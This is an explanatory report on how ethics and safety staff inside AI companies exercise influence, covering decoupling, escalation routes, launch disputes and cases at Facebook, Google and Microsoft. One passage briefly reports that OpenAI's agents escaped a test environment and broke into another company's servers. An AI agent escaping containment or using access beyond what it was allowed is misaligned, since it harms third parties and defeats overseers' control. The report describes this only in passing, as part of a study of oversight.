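# Ethics and Safety Staff Inside AI Companies: Authority, Internal Dissent and Grievance Mechanisms

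## Who ethics and safety staff are and what it would mean for them to function

Companies that build artificial intelligence employ people to judge whether their products and policies could harm anyone. Ethics staff assess how the technology affects people, under titles such as responsible AI, integrity or ethics. Safety staff test AI models for dangerous behavior and potential misuse, and work to prevent both. Both groups are paid by the company whose plans they examine. Much of their advice serves the company's interests, since biased or dangerous products can also lead to lawsuits and drive customers away. But some recommendations would delay a launch, reduce revenue or anger a government, and the company has to decide whether to follow them anyway.

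### The jobs

Responsible AI is the broadest label. *What does it mean to be a responsible AI practitioner* (Rismani and Moon, 2022) identifies seven occupations, based on 79 job postings from 2020 to 2022 and interviews with 14 practitioners: technical researcher, policy or social researcher, data scientist, engineer, manager, director and policy analyst. Data scientists test models against measures of fairness and transparency, managers bring ethics practices into product development, and policy analysts interpret policies and deal with policymakers.

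Integrity work developed at social media companies. New Public's *The case for integrity workers* reports that the Integrity Institute, founded by two former Facebook employees, uses "integrity workers" for people who tackle hate speech, disinformation, spam and more than a dozen other problems. Sahar Massachi, one of the founders, prefers "integrity" to "trust and safety", which suggests content moderators and policy people. In a podcast excerpted by the Berkman Klein Center (2022), Massachi explained that integrity has more to do with product design and how people abuse a system.

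Model safety staff work on the AI model itself, and their roles vary. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026) describes the work of two of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026. Tomek Korbak dealt with METR, a nonprofit evaluation firm, which was investigating how OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's servers. Mikita Balesni worked across companies on commitments to keep advanced models open to monitoring.

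Other staff decide which customers and uses are acceptable, work that could be called policy ethics. The head of ethical AI at Salesforce, a software company, told VentureBeat that an ethics office there helps set the company's "red lines". An employee of another software firm based a guideline for rejecting clients on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

The choice between "ethics" and "safety" is partly a matter of house style. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) found some form of "ethics" in only 16 of 424 articles on OpenAI's website. In 2024 the articles used "safe" or "safety" 687 times and "ethics" seven times. A search for ethics departments alone would miss most of the relevant people at such a company. The two words also imply different priorities. Wilfley and colleagues argue that OpenAI's executives used "safety" to stress catastrophe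 and drew attention away from nearer harms such as lost jobs.

### Where the jobs came from

Few of these posts existed before 2016. For *Owning Ethics* (2019), Metcalf, Moss and boyd interviewed 17 people who handled ethics at large technology companies, and nearly all named outside pressure as a primary reason their roles existed. The pressure came from scandals over the consultancy Cambridge Analytica's role in the 2016 US election and the Brexit referendum, racial bias in facial recognition and pre-trial risk scores, and tools for the battlefield and immigration enforcement.

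Facebook started its election integrity team, later renamed civic integrity, after the 2016 election and the revelations about Russian interference, a former employee recalled in a Berkman Klein Center (2021) transcript. Microsoft formed Aether, a committee of researchers, engineers, lawyers and policy staff, in 2016 according to Microsoft, or in 2017 according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *What Does an AI Ethicist Do?*. Microsoft added a full-time AI ethics post in 2018. It added an Office of Responsible AI in 2019, according to the *Aether Committee* page on Eric Horvitz's website. Google published its AI principles while employees were protesting against Project Maven, a Pentagon program for analyzing drone footage, according to Public Seminar (2024). In 2019 Google appointed an outside advisory board, which drew more protest, and disbanded it a week later, Axios reported in *Microsoft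 out-savvies Google on AI ethics* (2019).

The work has since become more formal. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people doing it. The people in the early studies were mostly individual enthusiasts who improvised, while those studied since 2023 more often have dedicated posts and set duties. Startups lag well behind because they are focused on staying in business.

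### Decoupling and ethics washing

A post that a company creates to answer its critics can serve that purpose simply by existing. The sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organizations keep elaborate departments, policies and programs, often with little connection to daily work, because outsiders expect them. A school or company with the expected offices looks responsible and gains support, whether or not the offices accomplish anything. But the expected rules often make work less efficient if they are strictly enforced, and an organization that openly dropped them would lose legitimacy. So it keeps the rules without applying them strictly. The result is decoupling, a gap between the policy an organization publishes and what it does day to day.

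Meyer and Rowan described how the gap persists. Managers delegate and avoid inspecting the work. Goals become vague, and data on results disappear. Hospitals, for example, "treat, not cure, patients". Employees settle conflicts through personal relations because the formal rules contradict each other. Boards and accrediting agencies also accept credentials without checking them. None of this requires anyone to lie, and Meyer and Rowan thought most participants act in good faith. They took no position on whether decoupled organizations serve society worse. They expected organizations in the same industry to have similar formal structures but differ considerably in practice, which is a reason to distrust organization charts as evidence of how a company works.

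*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to technology companies and separated two forms of it. A company has a gap between policy and practice if it promises fairness reviews and skips them, and a gap between means and ends if it holds every review but launches the same products regardless. The second gap is much harder for outsiders to detect, and Ali and colleagues consider AI ethics especially prone to it because nobody agrees on how to measure the results.

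Ethics washing, a harsher charge than decoupling, means that a company invents or exaggerates its concern for ethics to improve its reputation. Timnit Gebru, whom Google had dismissed as co-lead of its ethical AI team, told VentureBeat that corporate ethics work "serves as PR". A critic has to prove a motive to establish ethics washing, but can prove decoupling by comparing the company's policy with its conduct. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) describes a related process in which competition gradually weakens a review that may have had real influence at the start. For example, reviewers may get less time or lose the power to escalate disputes, though nobody has decided to ignore ethics.

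### Authority and the routes for disagreement

Staff in an advisory role can make recommendations but cannot stop a decision. Staff with sign-off authority must approve a release before it can go ahead. Many arrangements fall between the two. Microsoft describes Aether as advisory to its senior leadership. According to Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* submission, product teams must notify the Office of Responsible AI and take further governance steps for "sensitive uses", those that could affect people's physical safety, life opportunities or human rights. The duty to notify does not by itself let the office block a project.

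Ethics and safety teams are comparable to control functions in older industries, such as risk management or compliance, which check the units that earn the money. Whatever their formal power, staff who cannot settle a disagreement with a product team can try escalation, taking it to a higher level of the organization, for example from a product manager to a vice president and then to the chief executive or the board.

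Employees also have routes outside the ordinary chain of command. People often confuse them, although they lead to different results.

| Route | What it is for | What can come of it |
|---|---|---|
| Concern channel | Reporting a problem inside the company through a formal route, such as a hotline | An inquiry, if the company opens one |
| Grievance procedure | Contesting a decision through a set of steps | A ruling |
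| Ombuds office | Getting confidential, independent and impartial help with a problem | An informal solution; the office cannot impose a decision |
| Whistleblowing | Disclosing suspected wrongdoing to someone who could act on it, often a regulator or journalist | Outside investigation or publicity |

A dispute over whether a model is safe enough to release fits awkwardly into all four when it involves no broken rule or mistreated employee.

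Staff who use any of these routes risk retaliation, which is punishment for raising a concern. One person Ali and colleagues interviewed left an employer after realizing they might end up having to be "the whistle-blower", with no protection. Retaliation also silences other employees who have seen what happened to someone who spoke, which is called a chilling effect. ABC News reported that the three researchers dismissed by OpenAI warned of this effect in a letter to the company's safety oversight groups. They also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with working access inside an AI company.

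### A test of whether the staff function

If companies often create formal structures that have little effect on what they do, a pattern known as decoupling, then the existence of an office, a budget or a hotline is weak evidence that ethics and safety staff can function. A better test is whether a recommendation that would lose the company money or political favor changes the decision, and whether the person who made it can keep their job.

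The cost matters because a company may follow advice that costs it little even when the staff who give it have no authority. One of the people Metcalf and colleagues interviewed said that ethics "never makes you money" but "can save you a lot of money". Where caution saves money, executives would presumably take the same advice from a lawyer or an accountant. Keeping the job matters because a company that heeds a warning and then fires the person who gave it is unlikely to hear the next one. Employees who keep their jobs for years without ever changing a decision that was costly to change may be the kind of ornament Meyer and Rowan had in mind.

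A decision counts as "changed" if a product is delayed, released more narrowly, given an added safeguard or cancelled. One rejected recommendation doesn't prove that the staff are powerless, since they may have been wrong about the risk, or executives may have had good reasons to accept it. Judging the staff's influence requires looking at the pattern over many decisions, including whether anyone with authority had to consider and answer their objections.

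Some practitioners would object that the test underrates staff who shape a product early, because they may never need to fight over its launch. Alice Xiang, who led Sony's AI ethics work, told VentureBeat that the aim is the long-term health of the business and that reviews there start "even before people have written a single line of code". The objection is fair, but an office that nobody consults has no fights either, so success and failure are easier to tell apart when conflicts occur than when the record is peaceful.

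### Why the evidence is lopsided

Conflicts are also hard to sample fairly. When a company dismisses a researcher, the researcher can publish a letter and reporters can ask questions, but usually nobody announces that a product team dropped a feature because a colleague objected. Public cases therefore make internal staff look weaker than they are. Nobody can calculate by how much, because defeats also go unreported when an employee loses the argument and stays, or leaves quietly under a confidentiality agreement.

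The public cases also have competing explanations. OpenAI said that its three researchers had broken rules on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Balesni wrote that they had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. An employer in this position has a reputation and a legal position to protect, and a dismissed employee has a career to protect. Press accounts are good evidence that an event happened, when it happened and what each side said, but they rarely settle the motive and provide almost no evidence of how common such events are.

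Interviews reveal more about ordinary work. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews, with 27 participants on average, and only two used controlled experiments. In more than 120 of the 161, researchers reported that companies gave responsible AI work lower priority than other development. This agreement makes the complaint hard to dismiss, but it does not show how often that work succeeds. Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80 percent of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that were not implemented. That figure counts an auditor whose clients ignored one recommendation in fifty the same as one whose clients ignored them all.

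The choice of interviewees is another weakness. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 professionals and interviewed 25. Many of the others declined, some citing confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. Those who weren't interviewed may have had worse experiences or less eventful ones. Researchers' employers matter too. Five of the nine members of Deng's team work at Microsoft Research, so they know the field but also have a stake in how it looks.

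Company documents are the best source for what a company has promised and which office holds which formal power, but the company decides what goes into them. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) mentions new policies, training programs and an alliance with 18 universities to probe its systems for flaws, all of which Microsoft presumably wants known. Frimpong's comparison of Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft relies on such public documents and reports, so it can trace formal authority but cannot show how an objection is handled in a meeting. Statements against the speaker's interest deserve more weight. Microsoft gains nothing by understating Aether's power, so its description of the committee as advisory is believable. A former employee's statement that the company listened is also believable, since former employees have little to gain from saying so.

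Statistics from other industries can cover many firms over long periods and include measured outcomes, which AI companies cannot yet provide. Researchers can use data on banks or corporate hotlines to compare companies that have a given arrangement with companies that lack it. The comparison can mislead, since well-run companies may be the ones that adopt the arrangement. The results also may not apply to AI companies. A bank's losses appear in its accounts and a regulator may require it to have risk officers, whereas an ethics team often has no agreed measure of harm and no law requiring the company to have one.

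## How an ethics recommendation passes through a product decision

A new AI feature usually has a product manager, who controls its schedule and decides what the team works on. To change the feature, an ethics employee has to learn that it exists, get access to it, find a problem, propose a remedy and persuade the product manager to adopt it before launch. At most companies in the published research, ethics staff cannot force any of these steps, so a recommendation can fail at any of them.

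Most of the evidence comes from four interview studies. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 people at 19 organizations in late 2019. Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people, four of whom worked on machine learning outside ethics. For *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 ethics professionals at eight technology companies in 2023. They asked separately whether these people had established their procedures and whether the procedures changed products. For *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*, Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024) asked 16 people at 13 companies in 2023 what had persuaded companies to spend more on responsible AI. Two of these three researchers worked for a company that sells in this field.

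All four teams relied partly on referrals from people they had already interviewed, and none drew a random sample, so the interviews show how recommendations fail or succeed but not how often. Most interviewees dealt with problems such as unfair or toxic output, so the findings may apply less well to safety staff who test models for dangerous abilities.

### First contact

Ethics staff often have to find their own work. One person told Ahlawat and colleagues about a team that had engineers, designers and product managers but no product of its own, and had to look for other teams' products to work on. Such teams ran workshops, presented case studies of public failures and built relationships with engineers who might tell them about upcoming projects. The people who let them in often had a personal interest in ethics. Ali and colleagues found that staff worked closely with willing teams and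 sometimes gave up on indifferent ones. A team that sees no ethical problem in its product may therefore get the least scrutiny.

Ali and colleagues also interviewed people outside ethics, including a director they call Siva, who had never consulted his company's fairness team. He said that small teams could not audit every product and that ethical issues rarely surfaced because the company was "well-managed". Academics had publicly criticized his part of the company several times for racially biased algorithms. Ali and colleagues also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Only one of the six who replied had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. The sample is tiny, but the managers had no reason to play down their knowledge.

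An interviewee at a large financial company told Wang and colleagues that thousands of teams there work on thousands of models, and that about 80 percent of the models never get past the experimental stage. Reviewing all of them from the start would waste most of the effort. A company can avoid that waste by requiring a review once a team decides to launch, and some companies now do. An interviewee in Ahlawat's study recalled "banging on virtual doors" before leadership made the review process compulsory.

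Ethics staff may face resistance even when their role is official. In 2019, 14 of the 26 people whom Rakova and colleagues interviewed worked on responsible AI alone, and 11 did it as volunteers outside their official jobs. Formal duties have since become more common, but *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) reports that research has shown leaders frequently push back against people who advocate for more responsible technology.

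A product team that agrees to a review can still make it difficult. One team in Ahlawat's study did not give the ethics staff access to an interface that matched the finished product, so the staff had to write scripts to scrape the product's output. Other staff could not find out how a model worked because its developers had left without documenting it. One product manager said release dates were sometimes secret, which makes it hard to propose a fix that takes months.

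### Knowledge that never becomes a recommendation

Some harms go unreported because nobody has all the facts needed to recognize them. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (Gogoll, 2026) illustrates this with an imaginary insurance company. A data engineer builds a system that converts customers' addresses into neighborhood statistics, which reveal a good deal about race and income. The engineer knows how the system works. The actuaries know that it will set the price of health and life insurance. The lawyers know that many jurisdictions forbid pricing by race but have less clear rules about substitutes for it. The marketing team knows that the company advertises its fairness. Someone would have to combine these facts to see that the company may be charging people more because of their race while claiming to be fair.

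Gogoll argues that knowledge is lost in three ways as it moves between roles. Different people each hold only part of it. Engineers may miss its ethical meaning because their training leads them to treat the neighborhood statistics as data that improve predictions. If an engineer does see the problem, colleagues may discount the warning because they trust engineers on code but not on ethics. They might ask for another measurement, pass the matter to lawyers who don't understand the system, or reply that the actuaries are responsible for how the company uses it.

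He expresses the combined loss as a gap of 1 − *U*/*R*, where *R* is the number of ethically relevant connections in a decision and *U* is the number that somebody recognizes and colleagues take seriously enough to act on. In his example, a decision involves ten such connections. Six are visible to someone, staff recognize three, and one influences the decision, so the gap is 1 − 1/10, or 0.9.

The numbers are invented, but they help explain why a single remedy disappoints. Suppose ethics training enabled staff to recognize all six visible connections, but colleagues still acted on only a third of the warnings they heard. Two connections would influence the decision, and the gap would be 0.8. If colleagues instead acted on every warning but staff still recognized only three connections, the gap would be 0.7. Both improvements together would reduce the gap only to 0.4, because the other four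 connections would stay hidden until someone brought the facts together.

Gogoll concludes that ethical software development is "structurally blocked" unless a company addresses all three problems at once. That conclusion is too strong for a conceptual paper with no new data, and some recommendations in the interview studies did get through. His useful point is that a company can lose a warning even when nobody wants to suppress it.

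There is some direct evidence that people hold concerns back. In *Power and Play* (Widder, Dabbish and colleagues, 2024), three corporate teams and a group of activists, 16 people in all, played a card game about how AI products could go wrong, then told the researchers how it compared with their usual discussions. Corporate players said that "scope" limited what they could raise at work. They could discuss a flaw in a particular feature, but the climate impact of language models or a product's wider effects on society seemed out of place. Internal questionnaires reinforced this limit with specific questions, such as whether a model used protected demographic data.

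It also mattered whether managers were present. One player would not have mentioned worker exploitation, or the surveillance software on company laptops, in front of managers. Members of a team that played with its manager said they could speak freely, so hierarchy does not always silence people. The sample is small, but it suggests that employees keep some concerns to themselves, and a list of rejected recommendations would miss these.

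### Late consultation and missing numbers

Ethics staff can ask for less when a team consults them late. People in the study by Ali and colleagues had good experiences when a team consulted them during early design, since their advice could still change the project's direction. But teams often came to them after training a model and shortly before releasing it, when a serious remedy meant delaying the release. An engineer in Ahlawat's study had adapted by focusing on fixes that a team could apply at the end, rather than recommending that it collect new data, so the advice was weaker before any product manager could reject it.

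Teams seem to be checking for fairness problems earlier than they used to. Deng and colleagues found that in studies from 2024 and 2025, many teams looked for bias in their training data while they were still defining the problem. In earlier studies, teams often ignored fairness at that stage or reacted only after outsiders complained. However, an early check does not guarantee that anyone will postpone a launch because of the result.

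The product team may then ask for a number. Engineers who received a tool for measuring fairness asked one of Ali's interviewees whether the target was 80 or 85 percent, and often no law or standard set one. James, a doctoral student, had interned at a company that depended on user engagement. His team had the harder task of finding evidence that the company would lose more money by leaving harmful activity alone than by slowing it down. He saw no evidence that strong during his internship. The product team did not have to prove that its own plan was safe, so uncertainty favored the launch.

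Most of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed said they lacked measures that captured the effect of their work. Some thought misleading measures were more dangerous than missing ones, because their companies judged them by clicks or customer retention. Success is also hard to demonstrate, because prevented harms can't be counted. A product manager may have to weigh a harm that might never occur against a promised 20 percent contribution to this quarter's main goal.

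Better measurement helps, within limits. A team at a social media company had no demographic data, so it measured how much individual users' experiences differed and tried to reduce the differences. Another team added a fairness measure to its company's system for comparing versions of a product, so engineers could see the effect on fairness beside the effect on revenue or use. But someone who worked on that measure told Ahlawat and colleagues that getting people to act on it was a separate matter.

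### The launch decision

Ahlawat and colleagues concluded that ethics staff have much more control over finding problems than over fixing them. Measuring a problem has little effect on the product team, while fixing it may take up the team's time or force it to give up a feature. An applied scientist said the ethics team had three months for one important launch, and summed up the instructions as "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." The company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures.

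Product managers sometimes accept part of a recommendation. The same scientist's team wanted to restrict certain sensitive inputs and outputs of a generative AI product because people might misuse them. The product team considered the ability to handle them a selling point and kept it, but accepted stricter limits elsewhere in the product. This counts as a changed decision, but the ethics team did not get the change that would have been most expensive to make.

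Another compromise is to launch now and spread the repairs over later releases. A product team may also choose a quick patch. One company introduced a list of blocked words before public demonstrations of its new products, and the list broke its other systems. Such choices can leave known problems in place. Interviewees at different companies said staff had already known about some of the faults that made news after generative AI products came out.

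If the product manager refuses, staff can try to escalate, but they need a senior person to take their side. Morgan, a former engineer and ethics worker, told Ali and colleagues that sometimes no vice president would obstruct someone else's launch over an ethical issue. In Ahlawat's study, though, sympathetic executives helped push through safeguards that product leaders opposed.

Ethics staff differ on whether they want the final word. Many of Ahlawat's interviewees thought that their job was to provide accurate information and that product managers should weigh it against cost and benefits to users. Others want a veto. At a workshop that Rakova and colleagues held at a machine-learning conference, several of the 13 groups recommended a power to stop a system, which no other consideration could override. The participants had chosen to attend a session on responsible AI, so they were probably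 more likely to favor a veto than most people in the industry. With formal sign-off power, ethics staff would not have to persuade each product manager, but someone would still have to be willing to use it.

### Facebook's feed ranking

In a dispute at Facebook over how it ranked posts, staff had data, a specific remedy and a hearing with the chief executive. In 2018 the company began to rank posts by a score called "meaningful social interactions", which gave one point for a like and up to 30 for a substantial comment. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (2021), by Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz in The Wall Street Journal, describes the consequences using leaked internal documents. Facebook's researchers found that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage because it earned more interaction, and that false and violent material was unusually common among reshared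 posts.

The ranking formula favored posts that were likely to pass through long chains of users. In tests, removing this advantage from civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then proposed to Mark Zuckerberg that the company extend it to other subjects. According to Stepanov's notes, Zuckerberg was open to a test but would not launch the change if it significantly reduced the interaction score. Lars Backstrom, a Facebook vice president, said in the article that people will exploit any ranking formula, and that the company had an integrity team to find and reduce such problems.

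The policy team, which dealt with governments and political controversy, also raised objections. *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (2020), by Horwitz and Deepa Seetharaman in the Journal, describes a plan to reduce the influence of extremely active users. These users included many on the far right, so the change would have affected conservative material more. Joel Kaplan, the head of policy, argued that it could be unfair to people who were simply enthusiastic. Zuckerberg approved the plan but cut its strength by 80 percent. Kaplan told the Journal that such reviews were meant to bring rigor to the process and examine unintended effects.

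Integrity staff therefore changed both decisions, though by less than they had asked. Their advice was timely and backed by data, but it conflicted with a measure of engagement that the chief executive valued and met a political objection from another department. Kaplan's concern about fairness may have been sincere, and the documents do not establish how much weight it deserved. They do show that good evidence and access to top management were not enough to get the full recommendation adopted.

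### What persuades a product team

Practitioners mention fear of bad publicity more consistently than any other motive. All 16 people Wang and colleagues interviewed cited it, and several kept a list of other companies' failures to use in meetings. Nearly all also cited the law. One of Ahlawat's interviewees recommended using lawyers "as the arbitrator", because a single lawyer who declares something a legal requirement can overrule any number of unhappy executives.

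Both kinds of pressure can backfire. One company in Wang's study kept quiet about its responsible AI work because it feared journalists would criticize it. Privacy rules can also stop a company from collecting the data it needs to detect discrimination. One interviewee's team got around such a restriction by recording people's pronouns instead of their gender.

Customers and competitors give companies more positive reasons to act on ethics recommendations. An interviewee from a hiring company said that small firms could not risk biased systems and would not buy from a supplier they distrusted. Others saw cuts to ethics teams at large technology companies as a chance for rivals to present themselves as more responsible. A rival may be able to make that claim without doing much, because nobody agrees on how much responsibility is enough.

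Ethics staff can also make cooperation easier. Ahlawat's interviewees would try a measurement on one product, show that it was useful, and then build it into software that the whole company used. Dave, who worked in trust and safety, told Ali and colleagues that he found out who had influence on a team before he presented his results to it. Another of their interviewees, Kate, rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and instead offered to help them make a better product.

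A team may accept an unavoidable delay if it knows when the delay will end. One of Wang's interviewees used "time-boxes", in which a team postpones its launch by an agreed number of weeks and works on the problem until then. But the company is then rewarding effort, and users suffer the same harm if that effort fails. Another interviewee offered cooperative teams less compliance paperwork.

During crises such as elections and public unrest, some staff in Ahlawat's study temporarily had more freedom than usual to change a product. One engineer's emergency method of distinguishing types of sensitive content led to a broader, longer-lasting project.

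These accounts come from people describing what worked for them, and nobody has compared teams that used a tactic with similar teams that did not. The evidence is strongest for legal and reputational pressure because researchers who asked different questions in 2019 and 2023 heard the same answer. Appeals to conscience also worked sometimes, but they depended on finding a receptive colleague.

### When the company and the public disagree about a delay

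An invented example shows why some tactics work better than others. Suppose that fixing a flaw would delay a product by three weeks and cost the company $6 million this quarter. Without the fix, there is a 5 percent chance of $200 million in harm, so the expected harm is $10 million. Assume that the fix would eliminate the risk and that any harm would appear after the quarter ended.

| Whose gains and losses count | Cost of delay | Expected harm avoided | Net result of delay |
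|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Manager judged on this quarter | $6 million | $0 | −$6 million |
| Company that bears all the harm | $6 million | $10 million | +$4 million |
| Company that bears a tenth of the harm | $6 million | $1 million | −$5 million |
| Company and outsiders together | $6 million | $10 million | +$4 million |

If the company would pay for all the harm, through lawsuits and lost customers for example, the delay is worth $4 million to it on average. A manager judged on quarterly results will still refuse the delay. This conflict is internal to the company, and better procedures can resolve it. The company could refer the dispute to an executive who answers for several years of results, or charge the expected harm to the product's budget. It could also judge product managers partly on safety. Several of Ahlawat's interviewees had tried something similar by agreeing on shared performance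 goals with product teams.

Now suppose that outsiders would bear $9 million of the expected harm and the company only $1 million. The company gains $5 million by refusing the delay, although the company and outsiders together lose $4 million. Escalation cannot resolve this conflict between the company and the public, because a well-informed chief executive who pursues the company's financial interest will reach the same answer as the manager. Leaders may decide to protect outsiders at the company's expense, but that would change the company's goal as well as its procedure.

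The company gains from the delay only if it bears more than 60 percent of the $10 million in harm, because waiting costs $6 million. Liability, regulation, bad press and departing customers can all raise its share. That is probably why practitioners find lawyers and journalists so useful, since both turn harm to other people into a cost for the company.

Quick patches are popular because of the same arithmetic. A filter that costs $300,000 and halves the risk would cut the company's expected loss from $1 million to $500,000. The company would install it and still refuse the delay, leaving outsiders with an expected loss of $4.5 million.

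Refusing a recommendation can also be right. If the delay would only halve the risk, it would cost $6 million to avoid $5 million in expected harm, and launching on time would be better even after counting harm to outsiders. In a real dispute, nobody knows the probabilities this precisely, and each side can choose estimates that suit it. Still, Facebook's ranking dispute looks more like a conflict between the company and the public than one inside the company. The chief executive heard the proposal himself, and much of the damage from false or divisive posts would have fallen on people other than Facebook's shareholders.

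Staff who present ethics as business value argue from the part of the harm that the company would bear and leave out the rest. Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics", after the software industry's term for a product with just enough features to release. A product manager who worked on fairness told them that if the work conflicted strongly with product goals and there was no legal risk, there was "virtually no way" to get it done.

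Small groups of users lose out because helping them barely changes company-wide metrics. One engineer wanted to promote better local content about civic life, but the product team resisted because such content brought in so little of the product's traffic. Legal risk also led some ethics teams to shift most of their effort to compliance, which left less time for explaining how their systems reached decisions or giving users more control.

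A business case can support the wrong remedy. Executives at one social media company wanted to show less civic and political content of every kind to make the product more entertaining, and integrity staff had to argue that some of it was valuable. A company can also lower its risk of embarrassment by blocking outputs that mention certain identities, but the product then leaves out people with those identities.

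## Reporting lines, budgets and reorganizations

An ethics or safety team's power in a dispute depends on its place in the company. Its manager approves its plans, rates its members and decides which of their objections to pass upward. Another executive may set its budget, and a third may be able to move it to a different department or close it. The company can change these arrangements without changing the team's published duties.

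### How position sets power

If an ethics team reports to a product head whose bonus depends on launches and revenue, its objections to a launch first reach someone who would lose money by accepting them. A team under the general counsel avoids that problem, but lawyers may take little interest in harms that break no law. A team under the head of research can get access to a model early but may have no contact with the people who sell it. Reporting to the chief executive at least guarantees a hearing, although Facebook's integrity staff were heard by theirs in the dispute over feed ranking and still got less than they asked for.

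Headcount limits how many products a team can examine. Safety staff also need computing power, because testing a model means running it many thousands of times, and research on controlling large models often requires training or altering them. The same chips could serve paying customers or train the next product. A company can therefore pay a safety team's salaries in full and still prevent its experiments by giving it too little computing power.

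The power to close a team can affect its advice even if nobody uses it, because staff who fear the next reorganization may prefer recommendations that require little of the company. Reorganizing other teams can also hurt the ethics team. Ali and colleagues found that when product teams were reshuffled frequently, ethics staff lost the relationships and knowledge their work depended on. An ethics employee may spend months winning over a product manager, then have to start again with a successor who has never heard of the work.

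An ethics or safety team's influence depends on more than its place in the reporting structure. Frimpong treats ethical influence as rising and falling with leaders' priorities, public scrutiny and competition. A sympathetic vice president can protect a badly placed team for years, but the protection usually ends when the vice president leaves.

### Central teams and staff in product groups

Companies can keep ethics and safety staff in one central team or spread them among product teams, and each arrangement is weak where the other is strong.

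| | Central team | Staff spread across product groups |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the product | Often second-hand | Detailed and current |
| Time of first involvement | Often late | Can be at the first design meeting |
| Who rates the staff | A head of ethics or safety | Often the manager whose product they examine |
| Consistency | One standard for all products | Standards may differ between groups |
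| Problems that cross products | Someone can compare them | Each group may see only its own part |
| How the company can cut it | By closing the team, which outsiders may notice | By giving the staff other work, which outsiders rarely notice |

A company with 12 ethics staff and 60 product teams could put the staff in a central team, whose head could send six of them to one dangerous launch and bring them back a month later. If it instead put one person in each of 12 product teams, those teams would get daily attention and the other 48 would get none. The embedded staff would also need their product managers' approval to be promoted. Spreading staff out works better when there are enough of them to cover every team, or when most of the risk lies in a few products.

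A company can avoid much of the conflict by separating where people work from whom they report to. A safety engineer can sit with a product team every day while a central head of safety hires, rates and promotes that engineer. The engineer must then satisfy two sets of demands, and colleagues may be more guarded with someone who reports elsewhere, but the product manager can't punish an unwelcome finding with a poor performance rating. When a company announces that it is moving ethics staff closer to its products, it may be changing only where they sit or also whom they report to, and the change in reporting line matters more.

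Frimpong adds that AI governance already involves engineering, legal, policy, security and product staff, whose duties overlap. Spreading ethics work further can leave nobody clearly accountable. A central team gives people a place to take complaints, but other staff then have a reason to think that ethics is not their job.

### Google's Ethical AI team

Google's Ethical AI team, led by Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, belonged to the research division, so the executives above it controlled what it could publish. In 2020 Gebru, Mitchell and several co-authors wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. They argued that training the models used a lot of energy, that the models absorbed prejudice from internet text, and that their fluent output could mislead people. Google was already using language models in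 its search engine.

In November 2020 a vice president told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. Gebru asked who had objected and why, and said she would arrange a date to leave if she didn't get an answer. She also emailed an internal mailing list telling colleagues to stop writing diversity documents, saying they made no difference. Google refused her conditions and ended her employment immediately, citing the email to the list. The company said it was accepting her resignation, but Gebru said she had been fired.

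Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI division, told staff that the paper ignored research on making models more efficient and less biased. He also said the authors had submitted it for internal review a day before the deadline, although reviewers needed two weeks. Members of Gebru's team replied that reviewers often approved papers at equally short notice. Both statements can be true, because managers can still use a rule they seldom enforce when they want to stop a paper.

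The team then asked Google to offer Gebru her job back, guarantee researchers' freedom and remove the vice president from the team's reporting line. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition supporting Gebru. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, apologized that her departure had led some people to question their place at the company. In February 2021 Google moved the team into a new center for responsible AI under another vice president, Marian Croak, who reported to Dean. Alex Hanna, a team member, wrote that the team had been the last to know about a reorganization that its advocacy had prompted.

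Google dismissed Mitchell a day after announcing the reorganization. It said she had copied confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. Mitchell had reportedly been searching her own messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. On the same day, Dean announced new procedures for reviewing research and handling departures, and said the company should have handled Gebru's exit more sensitively.

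The two sides never agreed on why either woman lost her job, and Google's stated reasons concerned their conduct, which an employer might punish whatever the subject of their research. Still, the reporting line clearly mattered. Samy Bengio, Gebru's direct manager, wrote that the decision had stunned him, so a supportive manager could not protect her once more senior executives had decided. The dispute was over a paper, and no product launch depended on it. But research is a weak check on a company's products if the company can withhold it, particularly when the company doesn't give the authors the names of those who objected.

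### Microsoft and Meta

Microsoft's Ethics and Society team had about 30 members at its peak in 2020, Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton reported in the newsletter Platformer in March 2023. Its engineers, designers and philosophers helped product teams apply the principles that the company's Office of Responsible AI had written. A reorganization in October 2022 cut the team to about seven. John Montgomery, a corporate vice president, told staff that the chief executive and the chief technology officer were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly.

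An employee asked Montgomery to reconsider because the company's technology could harm society. He declined, saying the pressures had not changed. He also denied that the work was going away and said more of it would happen inside product teams. Microsoft eliminated the rest of the team in March 2023, during a round of 10,000 layoffs.

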